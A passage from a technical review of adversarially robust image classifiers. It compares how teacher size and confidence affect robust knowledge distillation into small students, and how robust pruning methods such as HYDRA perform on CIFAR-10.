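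It is also unclear how much the triangle term contributes. MMARD's attack and main matching term are essentially the same as AdaAD's, but Wang and colleagues left AdaAD out of their comparison. In a 300-pass test with one teacher, adding the triangle term raised robust accuracy from 52.05% to 52.50%. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the four-teacher test without it.

### Fifteen teachers and one student

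In a much broader test, Lee and Chung distilled each of 15 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench into a ResNet-18 with six methods, including ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The table lists the teachers by size, and the average covers all six methods. IGDM produced the best student for every teacher, though AdaAD tied with it once.

| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's accuracy | Average student | Best student |
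|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2M | 55.54% | 45.37% | 49.69% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 12.6M | 58.50% | 46.72% | 50.46% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 59.53% | 48.50% | 51.53% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 61.55% | 41.81% | 43.92% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 63.38% | 42.05% | 44.26% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5M | 67.73% | 48.10% | 50.79% |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.2M | 56.94% | 51.87% | 53.45% |
| WRN-34-R (a modified WRN-34) | 68.1M | 62.54% | 47.44% | 49.26% |
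| WRN-82-8 | 79.1M | 71.59% | 46.51% | 48.80% |
| WRN-34-15 | 108.5M | 60.41% | 48.84% | 52.26% |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.5M | 57.71% | 50.34% | 52.55% |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.8M | 64.20% | 50.20% | 52.28% |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.8M | 65.87% | 48.18% | 50.82% |
| WRN-70-16 | 266.8M | 70.69% | 46.40% | 48.66% |
| WRN-94-16 | 365.9M | 73.71% | 43.17% | 44.75% |

Among these teachers, parameter count has almost no correlation (0.06) with the average accuracy of their students. The four WRN-28-10 teachers are identical in size, yet their students' averages range from 41.81% to 48.50%. The students of a WRN-70-16, which is more than seven times as large, have the third-best average in the table.

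The teacher's own robustness is not a much better guide. Its correlation with the students' average robust accuracy is −0.33, which could easily be chance with only 15 teachers. No rule like the one Busbridge and colleagues found for language models holds for these networks. Two teachers with nearly equal robust accuracies, 63.38% and 64.20%, have students that average 42.05% and 50.20%.

The top row is the hardest result for the capacity-gap explanation to account for. That teacher has the same architecture as the student, so the student could match it exactly by copying its weights. Its students still averaged 45.37%, ten points below the teacher and below the 46.46% that the same network reached with TRADES and no teacher. A student can evidently fail to learn from a teacher that it has the capacity to match.

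The broader notion of learning capacity explains this better. The small PreActResNet-18 in the second row, which reached 58.50% without a teacher, learned from generated images that its students never saw. The students may have been able to represent a function like the teacher's but had too little data to find it. Lee and Chung say only that the capacity gap cannot fully explain the results. They attribute the failures to confident teachers and to attacks on the student that do not carry over to the teacher.

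Mirzadeh and colleagues' method uses assistants partly to reduce the difference in size between teacher and student at each step. In the results above, even teachers of the same size as the student did not always succeed, so a robust assistant in adversarial distillation would probably have to help in some other way, for example by giving softer labels than the original teacher.

Robust overfitting probably accounts for part of the spread among students of different teachers, as it did for SAAD's lead over RSLAD. In Lee and Chung's tests, RSLAD students' PGD-20 accuracy fell from its peak by 0.15 points with the WRN-34-10 teacher and 0.20 with the 64.20% WRN-70-16, but by 5.44 with the WRN-94-16 and 7.01 with the 63.38% WRN-28-10. If the published figures again describe the final weights, adding these losses back would shrink the spread among the four students from about 11 points to about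 4 without changing their order.

### Pairs of teachers from the same developers

Comparing unrelated networks can hide an effect of size, because their training differs in many ways. The table of 15 networks contains three pairs in which the same developers published a smaller and a larger network together, and these pairs come closest to differing only in size.

| Developers | Smaller teacher | Average student | Larger teacher | Average student | Difference |
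|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-82-8 (71.59%) | 46.51% | WRN-94-16 (73.71%) | 43.17% | −3.3 points |
| Gowal and colleagues | PreActResNet-18 (58.50%) | 46.72% | WRN-28-10 (63.38%) | 42.05% | −4.7 points |
| Chen and Lee | WRN-34-10 (56.94%) | 51.87% | WRN-34-20 (57.71%) | 50.34% | −1.5 points |

The larger teacher produces the worse student in every pair, with each of the six methods. This is the best evidence in the table that size matters, but there are only three pairs. If size had no effect, all three would favor the smaller teacher one time in eight. The six methods add less evidence than they seem to, because within each pair they all use the same two teachers.

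The pairs also don't isolate the effect of size. In each pair, the larger network is more robust, by 0.8 to 4.9 points, and may be more confident. Bartoldson and colleagues also used more computation for the larger of their networks. The pairs are therefore good evidence against the assumption that scaling up a given recipe produces a better teacher, but they don't show whether the harm comes from the number of parameters, the robustness or the confidence.

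The design that Busbridge and colleagues used could separate the effect of a teacher's size from that of its robustness. Researchers would train teachers of several sizes with one recipe, vary the amount of data until their robust accuracies matched, and then distil each into the same student. If the students still got worse as the teachers grew, greater teacher robustness could not be the reason. The teachers' confidence on attacked images would also be worth checking, since it can differ between equally robust teachers.

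For now, a developer who wants a robust ResNet-18 has little reason to pick the largest or most robust teacher. The best student in the 15-teacher test, at 53.45%, came from the WRN-34-10, which had the second-lowest robust accuracy of the teachers. Even with SAAD, Lee and Chung got a more robust student from the WRN-34-20 (52.69%) than from the WRN-94-16 (50.34%).

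## Why a strong teacher can harm a small student

The capacity-gap explanation of these failures rests on three premises:

- a small student cannot represent the function that a large teacher computes;
- the part it cannot represent grows as the teacher becomes larger or more robust;
- training the student to match that part anyway makes it less robust.

If all three hold, better teachers should eventually produce worse students, once the cost of the mismatch exceeds the benefit of better labels.

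The results for the 15 RobustBench teachers fit this explanation poorly. Despite the three matched pairs, a teacher's size barely predicted how well it taught, and even a ResNet-18 teacher failed with ResNet-18 students. The premise that forced matching reduces robustness does not depend on size, and it has held up best. The explanations below all keep that premise but attribute the mismatch to something other than size.

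### Matching the teacher's ranking instead of its probabilities

In *Adversarial Distillation Based on Slack Matching and Attribution Region Alignment*, Yin, Xiao and colleagues distilled five teachers, with robust accuracies from 51.72% to 59.64%, into a ResNet-18. With existing methods, the students did not improve as the teachers did, and some got worse. They attribute this to the KL divergence, which requires the student to reproduce the teacher's probabilities exactly. When the two networks' predictions are far apart, they argue, the student fits noise in the teacher's exact values and misses the general pattern.

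Their remedy, slack matching, asks only that the student rank the classes in the same order as the teacher. It maximizes the Spearman correlation

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of classes and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that the two networks give class $i$. Suppose the teacher gives cat 98%, dog 1.5% and truck 0.5%, and the student gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The rankings agree, so $\rho$ is 1 and the student has nothing to correct. The KL divergence is 0.42, and training on it would push the student towards 98%. Ranks change in jumps and so have no useful gradient, and Yin and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation. They also train the student to rely on the same regions of each picture as the teacher.

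The five-teacher experiment does not show that KL divergence caused the decline. All the existing methods in the comparison use it, so the cause could be anything else they share. Slack matching also changes two things at once, because a student that copies only the ranking no longer has to copy the feature that Lee and Chung blame, the teacher's confidence (how much of the probability it puts on one class).

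### Confident teachers and adversarial variance

Lee and Chung measure a teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its output, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. They compared two helpful teachers, whose students beat the TRADES baseline by more than 3 points on average, with two harmful ones, whose students fell more than 3 points below it. On images altered to fool the student, the harmful teachers' outputs mostly had low entropy, while the helpful teachers' outputs ranged widely in entropy.

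A soft label with 99.9% on one class is almost the same as an ordinary label. Distillation from a very confident teacher is therefore close to plain adversarial training, and it brings back robust overfitting. To trace how this happens, Lee and Chung define adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's output under attack depends on the particular training pictures it saw. Let $\hat y_D$ be the attacked output of a student trained on dataset $D$. Then

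$$\bar y = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\log \hat y_D]\big), \qquad \mathrm{AVar} = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y_D)\big]$$

where $\bar y$ is a geometric average of the outputs and $Z$ makes its probabilities add up to 1. The expected cross-entropy loss under attack splits exactly into this variance, a bias term for the distance between the average output and the truth, and a term for noise in the labels. To estimate the variance, they split CIFAR-10 into two halves of 25,000 pictures, distilled one student on each half, attacked both, and compared their outputs. They then repeated this with a second random split.

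The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 student trained with RSLAD. Overfitting is the fall in the student's PGD-20 accuracy from its peak to the end of training. The last column is the share of training images that are transferable, a property defined below.

| Teacher | Developers | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Overfitting | Adversarial variance | Transferable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
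| WRN-34-10 | Chen and Lee | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 0.0059 | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 | Gowal and colleagues | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 0.3058 | 14.9% |

The smallest of the four teachers produced the highest variance and the worst student, so size does not explain the order. But these teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, and Lee and Chung ran a better-controlled experiment with the WRN-70-16 alone. They mixed the true label $y$ into its outputs:

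$$t_\alpha(x) = (1-\alpha)\,T(x) + \alpha\, y$$

Raising $\alpha$ makes the target more confident without changing the teacher's size or robustness. Adversarial variance rose steadily with $\alpha$, and overfitting rose with it. This is the clearest evidence that confident targets alone cause harm.

This is weaker evidence for Lee and Chung's claim that variance causes the overfitting. Two students that memorize different halves of a dataset will disagree about new pictures, so high variance may be another measure of memorization rather than a cause of it.

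### Transferable adversarial samples

Lee and Chung then asked why some teachers stay so confident on the student's attacked pictures. Let $\delta_S$ be the change that an attack on the student finds for a picture, and $\delta_T$ the change that an attack on the teacher finds. The picture is a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

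A picture is transferable if an attack designed to fool the student moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under an attack designed to fool the teacher as to its output on the clean picture. When a picture is not transferable, the attack that confuses the student hardly affects the teacher, which usually still gives a confident answer.

Across the 15 teachers in the published figures, the transferable share has a correlation of 0.94 with the average student's robust accuracy. Neither the teacher's size nor its own robust accuracy correlates nearly as strongly. However, the transferable share is partly a result of the distillation, since it depends on attacks against the trained student. For the WRN-94-16 teacher, the share was 19.9% with an RSLAD student and 32.6% with a SAAD student. A developer would also have to train a student before computing the share, which limits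 its use for choosing a teacher.

Lee and Chung tested the two kinds of picture separately with the WRN-94-16. They trained a student on all 50,000 pictures for 90 passes, sorted the pictures once, and continued on one group only. Final robust accuracy was 44.00% for the student that continued on the 4,839 transferable pictures, 43.05% for the one that continued on the other 45,161, and 44.42% for one that kept them all. Continuing on a tenth of the data therefore worked almost as well as continuing on all of it. But the two groups differed by less than a percentage point, and removing the supposedly harmful pictures did not improve robustness. Lee and Chung attribute the lack of improvement to the smaller number of pictures, and chose to reweight the pictures instead of discarding any.

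### How SAAD weights the pictures

SAAD multiplies each picture's distillation loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked picture:

$$w_i = H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)$$

If the teacher gives a picture 60%, 30% and 10% for three classes, the picture's weight is 0.90. If it gives another picture 99.9% for one class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, that picture's weight is 0.01, so the first counts about ninety times as much. Yin and colleagues do the opposite when the teacher is right, giving a picture more weight the more confident the teacher is, though their student does not have to copy that confidence.

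Entropy stands in for transferability because it requires no separate attack on the teacher. It is a fair substitute. If one picks a transferable and a non-transferable picture at random, the transferable one has the higher entropy about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung also derive a lower bound on transferability from the entropy, but concede that it is "vacuous in practice" for overconfident teachers. In fact, for any teacher, the bound can guarantee that a picture is transferable only when the teacher gives every class the same probability. The bound is $H + \log m$, where $m$ is the teacher's smallest class probability under its own attack. With ten classes, $H$ is at most $\log 10$ and $m$ is at most 1/10, so the bound is at most zero, and the case for the weighting rests on experiments.

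With the WRN-94-16 teacher, SAAD reduced overfitting from 5.44 points to 0.93 and adversarial variance from 0.0834 to 0.0385. But this comparison is with plain RSLAD, and SAAD also uses the AdaAD and IGDM losses and weight averaging. A separate experiment with the 63.38% teacher gives a better estimate of the weighting's effect. Adding the weighting to RSLAD raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older optimization-based attack, from 42.22% to 50.46%. Weight averaging without the weighting reached 48.16%. The weighting therefore appears to add at least two points of its own, while lowering clean accuracy by about two points.

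The uncertain labels that SAAD favours are rarely wrong. Lee and Chung checked two teachers on the 20% of attacked training images where their entropy was highest, and both still predicted the correct class more than 94% of the time.

### Pictures that small networks cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) say that their earlier result, a shortage of transferable pictures, describes how distillation fails but does not explain why. Their second explanation starts by counting the training pictures that a given architecture never learns.

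For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers in the table above. They took every network at its peak robust test accuracy, before most of the overfitting, and attacked all 50,000 training images with PGD-10. The images that all 60 networks misclassified form the robustly unlearnable set.

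| Architecture | Misclassified by all 60 | Correctly classified by all 60 |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the training pictures for MobileNetV2 to 3% for the WRN-34-10. (The paper prints the same two WRN-34-10 figures for CIFAR-100, so one pair is probably a copying error, but the WRN-28-10 shows the same trend.) The set is also smaller when the attack is weaker. It contains only 38 pictures for a ResNet-18 trained and tested at a limit of 2/255 instead of 8/255.

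Lee and Chung conclude that large networks can use robust features that small ones cannot represent. If they are right, there is still a capacity gap, but it affects only some images.

Part of the decline in the unlearnable set reflects greater variation between runs. In the right-hand column, the number of pictures that all 60 networks classify correctly is lowest for the WRN-34-10, though it should rise with size if larger networks simply learned more. Many pictures have instead moved from "always wrong" to "right in some runs".

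The counts for each training method raise a more serious doubt. For each method, the next table gives the number of pictures that all ten networks misclassified and the teacher's average entropy on the unlearnable pictures.

| Training | Teacher's entropy | MobileNetV2 | WRN-34-10 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Lee's teacher | 1.906 | 11,926 | 9,682 | 19% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues' teacher | 1.582 | 13,575 | 6,861 | 49% |
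| Bartoldson and colleagues' teacher | 0.872 | 12,948 | 3,112 | 76% |
| Gowal and colleagues' teacher | 0.198 | 13,357 | 2,579 | 81% |
| Plain adversarial training | – | 13,898 | 2,608 | 81% |

With the least confident teacher, a network about twenty times larger learns hardly any more of these pictures. The number left unlearned falls more with network size when the labels are more confident. This may be because students of an uncertain teacher copy its uncertainty whatever their size, or because large networks given confident labels have already memorized many of the difficult pictures by the time their test accuracy peaks. In either case, the decrease from 8,979 to 1,559 does not cleanly measure what each architecture can represent.

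All these counts come from pictures that the networks trained on, so they could reflect either learning or memorizing. Leaving the difficult pictures out of training and then testing the networks on them would show which. If larger networks still classified many more of them correctly under attack than smaller ones, the case for missing features would be much stronger.

### The theorem on good and bad teachers

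Lee and Chung analyse a simplified problem with two classes, +1 and −1, to show how confident labels on unlearnable pictures could harm a student. Each input consists of a few patches of $d$ numbers. One patch contains a signal that reveals the label, and the others contain random noise. The signal lies along a direction $u$ in learnable inputs and along a perpendicular direction $v$ in the few unlearnable ones.

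The student is a two-layer network whose weights are fixed at zero along $v$, so it cannot detect that signal. Both teachers are robust and confident on learnable inputs. On unlearnable inputs, the "good" teacher gives each class a probability of one half, while the "bad" teacher uses $v$ and is confident and correct. The "bad" teacher is the better classifier, and its label refers only to its effect on this student.

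According to the theorem, both students learn $u$ with high probability. The student's robust error on new learnable inputs goes to zero with the good teacher, but with the bad teacher it is no better than guessing, staying at one half or more apart from a vanishing term. The same happens in adversarial training without a teacher, where the robust error goes to zero if all the training inputs are learnable and stays at one half or more if a few are not.

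The proof follows the gradient. Let $z$ be the student's score for the correct label, $\sigma(z)$ the probability it corresponds to, and $t$ the teacher's probability for that label. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to $z$ is

$$\sigma(z) - t$$

1. Nearly all inputs contain $u$, so the student learns it early. It then agrees with the teacher on learnable inputs, and their gradients fade.
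2. On an unlearnable input, the student gets nothing from the signal patch and starts with $\sigma(z)$ near 1/2. With the bad teacher $t$ is almost 1, so the derivative stays near −1/2 and training keeps trying to raise the score.
3. Only the noise patches of that input can raise it. The weights grow along the noise, slowly at first and then faster, until the student has memorized the noise of at least one unlearnable input.
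4. At test time, an attacker adds a small amount of the memorized noise to a new input, with its sign chosen to favour the wrong label. The student's response to it outweighs its response to $u$.
5. With the good teacher $t$ is 1/2, so the derivative starts near zero and any drift in the score produces a gradient that reverses it. The response to noise stays at its initial level for longer than a student of the bad teacher takes to memorize.

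The conclusion depends on the student being unable to represent $v$, which Lee and Chung assume. The theorem shows what would follow if small networks could not represent certain robust features, but it gives no evidence that a ResNet-18 has this limitation.

The attack used in training is also unusually narrow. It can only weaken the signal patch, while the attacker at test time can change every patch. Lee and Chung regard this as an idealized setting, and argue that a failure even there must come from the teacher's labels. But the narrow attack also means the student never trains against the attack that defeats it. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack could exploit memorized noise as soon as it appeared, and training would then discourage the memorization.

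Finally, the proof requires $d$ to be at least on the order of the number of training inputs squared, and allows at most about $\log d$ unlearnable inputs. For CIFAR-10, ignoring constants, that means 2.5 billion values per picture instead of 3,072, and about 22 unlearnable pictures instead of 5,217. The mechanism may not need such extreme conditions. Lee and Chung simulated the model with 200 inputs and patches of 100 numbers, far outside the proven range, and students of the bad teacher still reached 100% robust accuracy in training, but their robust accuracy collapsed in testing.

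### Tests on CIFAR-10

Lee and Chung looked for the same behaviour in a ResNet-18. They built training sets from learnable pictures and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. As the unlearnable share grew, robust test accuracy fell under both plain adversarial training and distillation from the confident WRN-28-10. With Chen and Lee's uncertain WRN-34-10 as the teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable even at 20%. The student's robust accuracy on the training pictures stayed below 100%, which suggests the student was not memorizing the difficult ones.

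Another experiment shuffled the labels of only the unlearnable pictures. Under plain adversarial training, a ResNet-18 still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those pictures, and its test accuracy followed the same curve as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable pictures seriously reduced test accuracy. The network was evidently learning nothing useful from the correct labels of the unlearnable pictures.

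This also weakens the premise that the student cannot represent what the teacher computes. A network that can fit arbitrary labels on these pictures, even under attack, can also match a confident teacher's outputs on them. The student fails to find a way of matching the teacher that also works on new pictures.

The errors on test pictures also resemble those in the theorem. Between its best checkpoint and its last, the network trained with plain adversarial training lost its robustness on 10.21% of the test pictures. The final network still classified more than 95% of these pictures correctly without an attack, but almost none under an attack of size 8/255. It had kept the features that identify the class, but the pictures had become easier to push across a decision boundary.

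### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If confidence on unlearnable pictures harms the student, it should predict which teachers will fail. Training 60 networks to find those pictures would take a lot of compute, so Lee and Chung train one small network with plain adversarial training instead. They take the training pictures that it misclassifies under attack at its peak and measure each teacher's average entropy on attacked versions of them. Across 19 RobustBench networks, this score correlated above 0.9 with the student's robust accuracy, while the teacher's own accuracy predicted it poorly. Unlike the transferable share, the score can be computed before any distillation.

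They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, including ARD, RSLAD, AdaAD and IGDM. The student figures are averages over the five methods.

| | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | WRN-70-16 | WRN-34-20 |
| Entropy on unlearnable pictures | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Teacher's robust accuracy | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Student's robust accuracy | 40.68% | 50.59% |
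| Student's PGD-20 accuracy | 42.46% | 54.97% |
| Fall from peak to end of training | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

The students differ by ten points in favour of the less robust teacher, and all five methods did better with it. The choice of teacher matters more here than the choice of method, because the methods' results differ by at most 5.5 points with either teacher.

Robust overfitting explains only part of the difference. If the drops in the last row are in PGD-20 accuracy, adding them back gives peaks of about 49.7% and 55.5%, so early stopping would reduce the gap from 12.5 points to about 6. The theorem concerns memorization late in training and does not obviously explain the remaining gap. The two teachers also differ in size, robustness and training data, any of which could contribute.

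Results at different attack limits give the theory some further support. At 8/255, the accuracy under attack of ResNet-18 students ranged from 41.85% to 55.47% across the four teachers in the earlier table, in the same order as the teachers' entropy. At 2/255, where the unlearnable set almost disappears, it ranged only from 79.46% to 81.42%. The theory predicts this narrowing, but students might well differ less on an easier task anyway.

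### Whether the limit is size or data

A confident teacher can fail even when it is no larger than its student. Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training and saved it twice, at its peak and at the end, when it had overfitted. They used each copy to teach a new ResNet-18. The peak copy reduced the student's overfitting, and the final copy made it worse.

The teacher and student had the same architecture, so the student could represent any feature the teacher relied on. The teacher's confidence on difficult pictures presumably came from memorizing them. The theorem does not cover such a teacher, because it assumes that neither teacher responds to the noise in individual inputs. The experiment supports the claim that confident labels cause overfitting, and shows that this overfitting does not require a difference in capacity.

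One of the 15 RobustBench teachers, a PreActResNet-18, is about the size of its students but was trained on generated images that were not in their training data. Only 42% of the training images were transferable between it and its RSLAD student, so a shortage of data may also make images non-transferable.

All 60 networks behind each unlearnable count trained on the same 50,000 pictures, so "unlearnable" could mean unlearnable by a ResNet-18 with any amount of data, or only with this much. Adding generated pictures to the training set and counting again would help separate the two. If the ResNet-18's count dropped a lot, much of what looks like a limit of network size would be a shortage of data.

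### How far the two explanations agree

In both papers, Lee and Chung trace the harm to a teacher that stays confident on pictures where attacks fool the student. Matching that confidence leads the student to memorize, which causes robust overfitting. The label-mixing experiment, the pictures with shuffled labels and the overfitted ResNet-18 teacher all support this part of the explanation.

The earlier paper concludes that the capacity gap is not the main obstacle, while the later one attributes the problem to features that a small student cannot represent. The evidence for harmful confidence is much stronger than the evidence for missing features, which depends on counts of unlearnable pictures and an assumption in the theorem.

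The two explanations also involve different sets of pictures. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, about 80% of the training pictures are non-transferable, and SAAD reduces the weight of most of them. The unlearnable set of a ResNet-18 contains only about 10%. If the later explanation is right, replacing the teacher's confident labels with uncertain ones on those 5,217 pictures, and leaving the other 44,783 unchanged, should be enough to prevent the overfitting. If the student still overfitted, the cause would have to include confident labels on pictures it can learn.

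## Robust pruning

Pruning starts from the large network's own weights, so the small network does not have to learn to imitate a teacher. Ordinary pruning deletes the weights that matter least on clean images, but some of them may matter a good deal under attack. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reviews several experiments that all suggest naive compression can lower robustness, while compression that takes robustness into account can preserve it.

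Robust networks also seem harder to prune. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?* that adversarial training left fewer weights near zero than ordinary training did in VGG-16, an older image classifier.

*HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured how sparsity affects accuracy in a small network of 460,000 parameters by training versions with different shares of the weights missing from the start. At 75% sparsity, ordinary training kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy, while adversarial training kept only 74% of its robust accuracy. Larger networks lost less, but their robustness still fell faster than their clean accuracy.

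### How HYDRA chooses weights

Let $\theta$ be the weights of an adversarially trained network and $m$ a mask with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. Robust pruning looks for the mask with at most $k$ ones that gives the lowest loss under attack:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta \odot m,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

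Here $N$ is the number of weights and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Ordinary pruning has the same constraint but uses the loss on clean images. Nobody can try every mask for a network with millions of weights, so HYDRA learns a score for each weight.

1. The trainer trains the full network adversarially for 100 passes over the data.
2. Each weight gets a starting score proportional to the weight itself, rescaled within its layer.
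3. The weights stay frozen for 20 passes while the scores change. For each batch, the trainer switches on only the $k$ weights with the largest scores (ignoring sign), attacks this pruned network, and uses the gradient of the loss to update all the scores.
4. The trainer keeps the highest-scoring weights and deletes the rest, taking the same share from every layer.
5. The surviving weights train adversarially for another 100 passes, starting from their old values.

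A weight that is switched off in step 3 still has its score updated, so it can be switched back on later. The mask is a step function with no useful gradient, so the trainer treats its slope as 1.

The usual alternative is to delete the smallest weights without a search. Sehwag and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, starting from the same robust VGG-16 with 15.3 million parameters and fine-tuning in the same way. Training used 500,000 extra images. The table gives accuracy on clean images, then under a 50-step PGD attack. The full network scored 82.7% and 51.9%, respectively.

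| | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.9 / 48.7 | 73.2 / 41.7 |
| Smallest weights deleted | 78.8 / 47.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 63.2 / 34.1 |
| Sparse network trained from scratch | 74.7 / 45.6 | 71.5 / 42.3 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

HYDRA's lead in robustness grows from 1.8 points at 90% sparsity to 7.6 points at 99%. It deletes some large weights and keeps some small ones, but weight size is still a good starting point for its scores. With random starting scores, HYDRA reached only about 45% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, slightly worse than training from scratch.

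Gradient masking does not explain these results. Pruning lowered accuracy by 3.5 points under AutoAttack, from 48.3% for the full network to 44.8% for the 95% sparse one, compared with 3.2 points under PGD.

### Training a small network directly

Earlier research on ordinary pruning had suggested that starting with a large network is unnecessary, because a small one trained from scratch can do as well as a pruned one of the same shape. Ye and colleagues tested whether this holds under adversarial training. Their method prunes during training, using a penalty that pulls the weights towards a sparse copy of the network. This copy is updated as the weights change, and by the end of training the weights to be deleted are close to zero.

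They deleted whole filters, so each pruned network had the same shape as an ordinary narrow network. Their smallest MNIST network had about 13,000 parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, this network had given the same answer for every input. It did so again here, scoring 11.35% whether or not it was attacked. Pruning a network eight times as wide to the same shape gave 97.31% accuracy on clean images and 92.16% under PGD.

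The collapse therefore shows the size at which training fails. A network of this shape can classify MNIST digits robustly, but training from an ordinary initialization does not reach the weights to do it. Mądry and colleagues had attributed the collapse to a lack of capacity. Ye and colleagues instead suggest that extra parameters help the optimization converge, while small networks get stuck at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

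They also tried seven ways of setting the initial weights with three optimizers, running each combination ten times, and concluded that training such a network from scratch is extremely difficult. But one combination, the Adam optimizer with uniformly distributed initial weights, averaged 78.86% clean accuracy and 70.47% accuracy under attack. If a failed run scores 11.35%, at least eight of the ten runs must have avoided collapse to produce that clean average. The large network is one way to reach a good starting point, and there may be others that take less compute.

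Pruning helps much less for networks closer in size to those used on phones. The next table gives Ye and colleagues' clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 for narrowed versions of ResNet-18. The parameter counts for the narrower networks are estimates. The last column gives the most robust result from pruning several wider networks, and choosing the best result slightly favours pruning.

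| Width relative to ResNet-18 | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | about 45,000 | 57.16 / 34.40 | 64.52 / 38.01 |
| 1/8 | about 175,000 | 71.16 / 42.45 | 73.36 / 43.17 |
| 1/4 | about 0.7M | 77.35 / 44.99 | 78.85 / 47.19 |
| 1/2 | about 2.8M | 77.26 / 47.28 | 81.83 / 48.00 |
| 1 | 11.2M | 82.71 / 49.31 | – |

At 2.8 million parameters, slightly more than MobileNetV2 has, pruning gained 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 4.6 points of clean accuracy. Only the smallest network gained more than three points of robust accuracy. Training a robust network evidently takes more capacity than storing one, but on CIFAR-10 the difference is large only for networks far smaller than those in most papers.

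The size of the starting network mattered little for the smallest target. Robust accuracy stayed between 37.78% and 38.01% for starting networks from two to sixteen times as wide. These results show no sign of the decline seen in some students with larger teachers, though on MNIST the widest starting network gave a worse result (87.79%) than the one half as wide.

### Robust subnetworks in untrained networks

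HYDRA's search also works on networks that are not robust at all. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinary VGG-16 with 0% accuracy under PGD and used the robust loss to choose which half of its weights to delete. Without fine-tuning, the pruned network had 43.5% accuracy under the same attack.

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021) started from random weights and never changed them. They only learned which weights to keep, while attacking the network with seven PGD steps. In a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10, a subnetwork with 20% of the random weights had accuracy within 2.08 points of the adversarially trained full network under PGD-20, and within 2.43 points on clean images. Keeping more than about 60% of the weights worked badly because the subnetwork was too similar to the original random network. Keeping 5% also worked badly because too few weights remained.

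Fu and colleagues describe this as robustness without any model training. The weights are untrained, but the search uses gradient descent on attacked pictures to set millions of scores, so it is adversarial training of scores instead of weights. The result still matters for capacity because it suggests that much of what a robust network stores is the pattern of its connections.

A randomly initialized network seems to need many weights to contain a robust subnetwork. On ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 4/255, a subnetwork of ResNet-101 with 10.6 million weights reached 26.68% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 25.46% for a trained ResNet-18 of similar size. A subnetwork of the smaller ResNet-50, with 9.4 million weights, reached only 21.99%. Fu and colleagues also failed to find good subnetworks by deleting whole channels.

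These figures need confirmation because Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, had trouble reproducing the CIFAR-10 results and reported a discrepancy of around 15 points. In their rerun, subnetworks at 90% sparsity reached 14.31% accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 and 26.99% for VGG-16. They invited the submission of original checkpoints, so the discrepancy may come from the rerun.

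### Pruning methods under AutoAttack

That rerun was part of a benchmark by Piras and colleagues, who found 26 pruning methods designed for robustness, 17 of which had never been tested with AutoAttack. They retrained the eleven that had usable code, using the same networks and datasets for each, and tested them all with AutoAttack at 8/255. They retrained HYDRA without the extra images it had originally used.

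The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for unstructured pruning. HARP (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2023) learns scores as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to delete from each layer. FlyingBird prunes during a single adversarial training run, repeatedly deleting small weights and restoring deleted ones that have large gradients. LAMP is a low-compute rule for dividing the sparsity among layers. A dash means Piras and colleagues list no full network for the method.

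| Network and method | Full network | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
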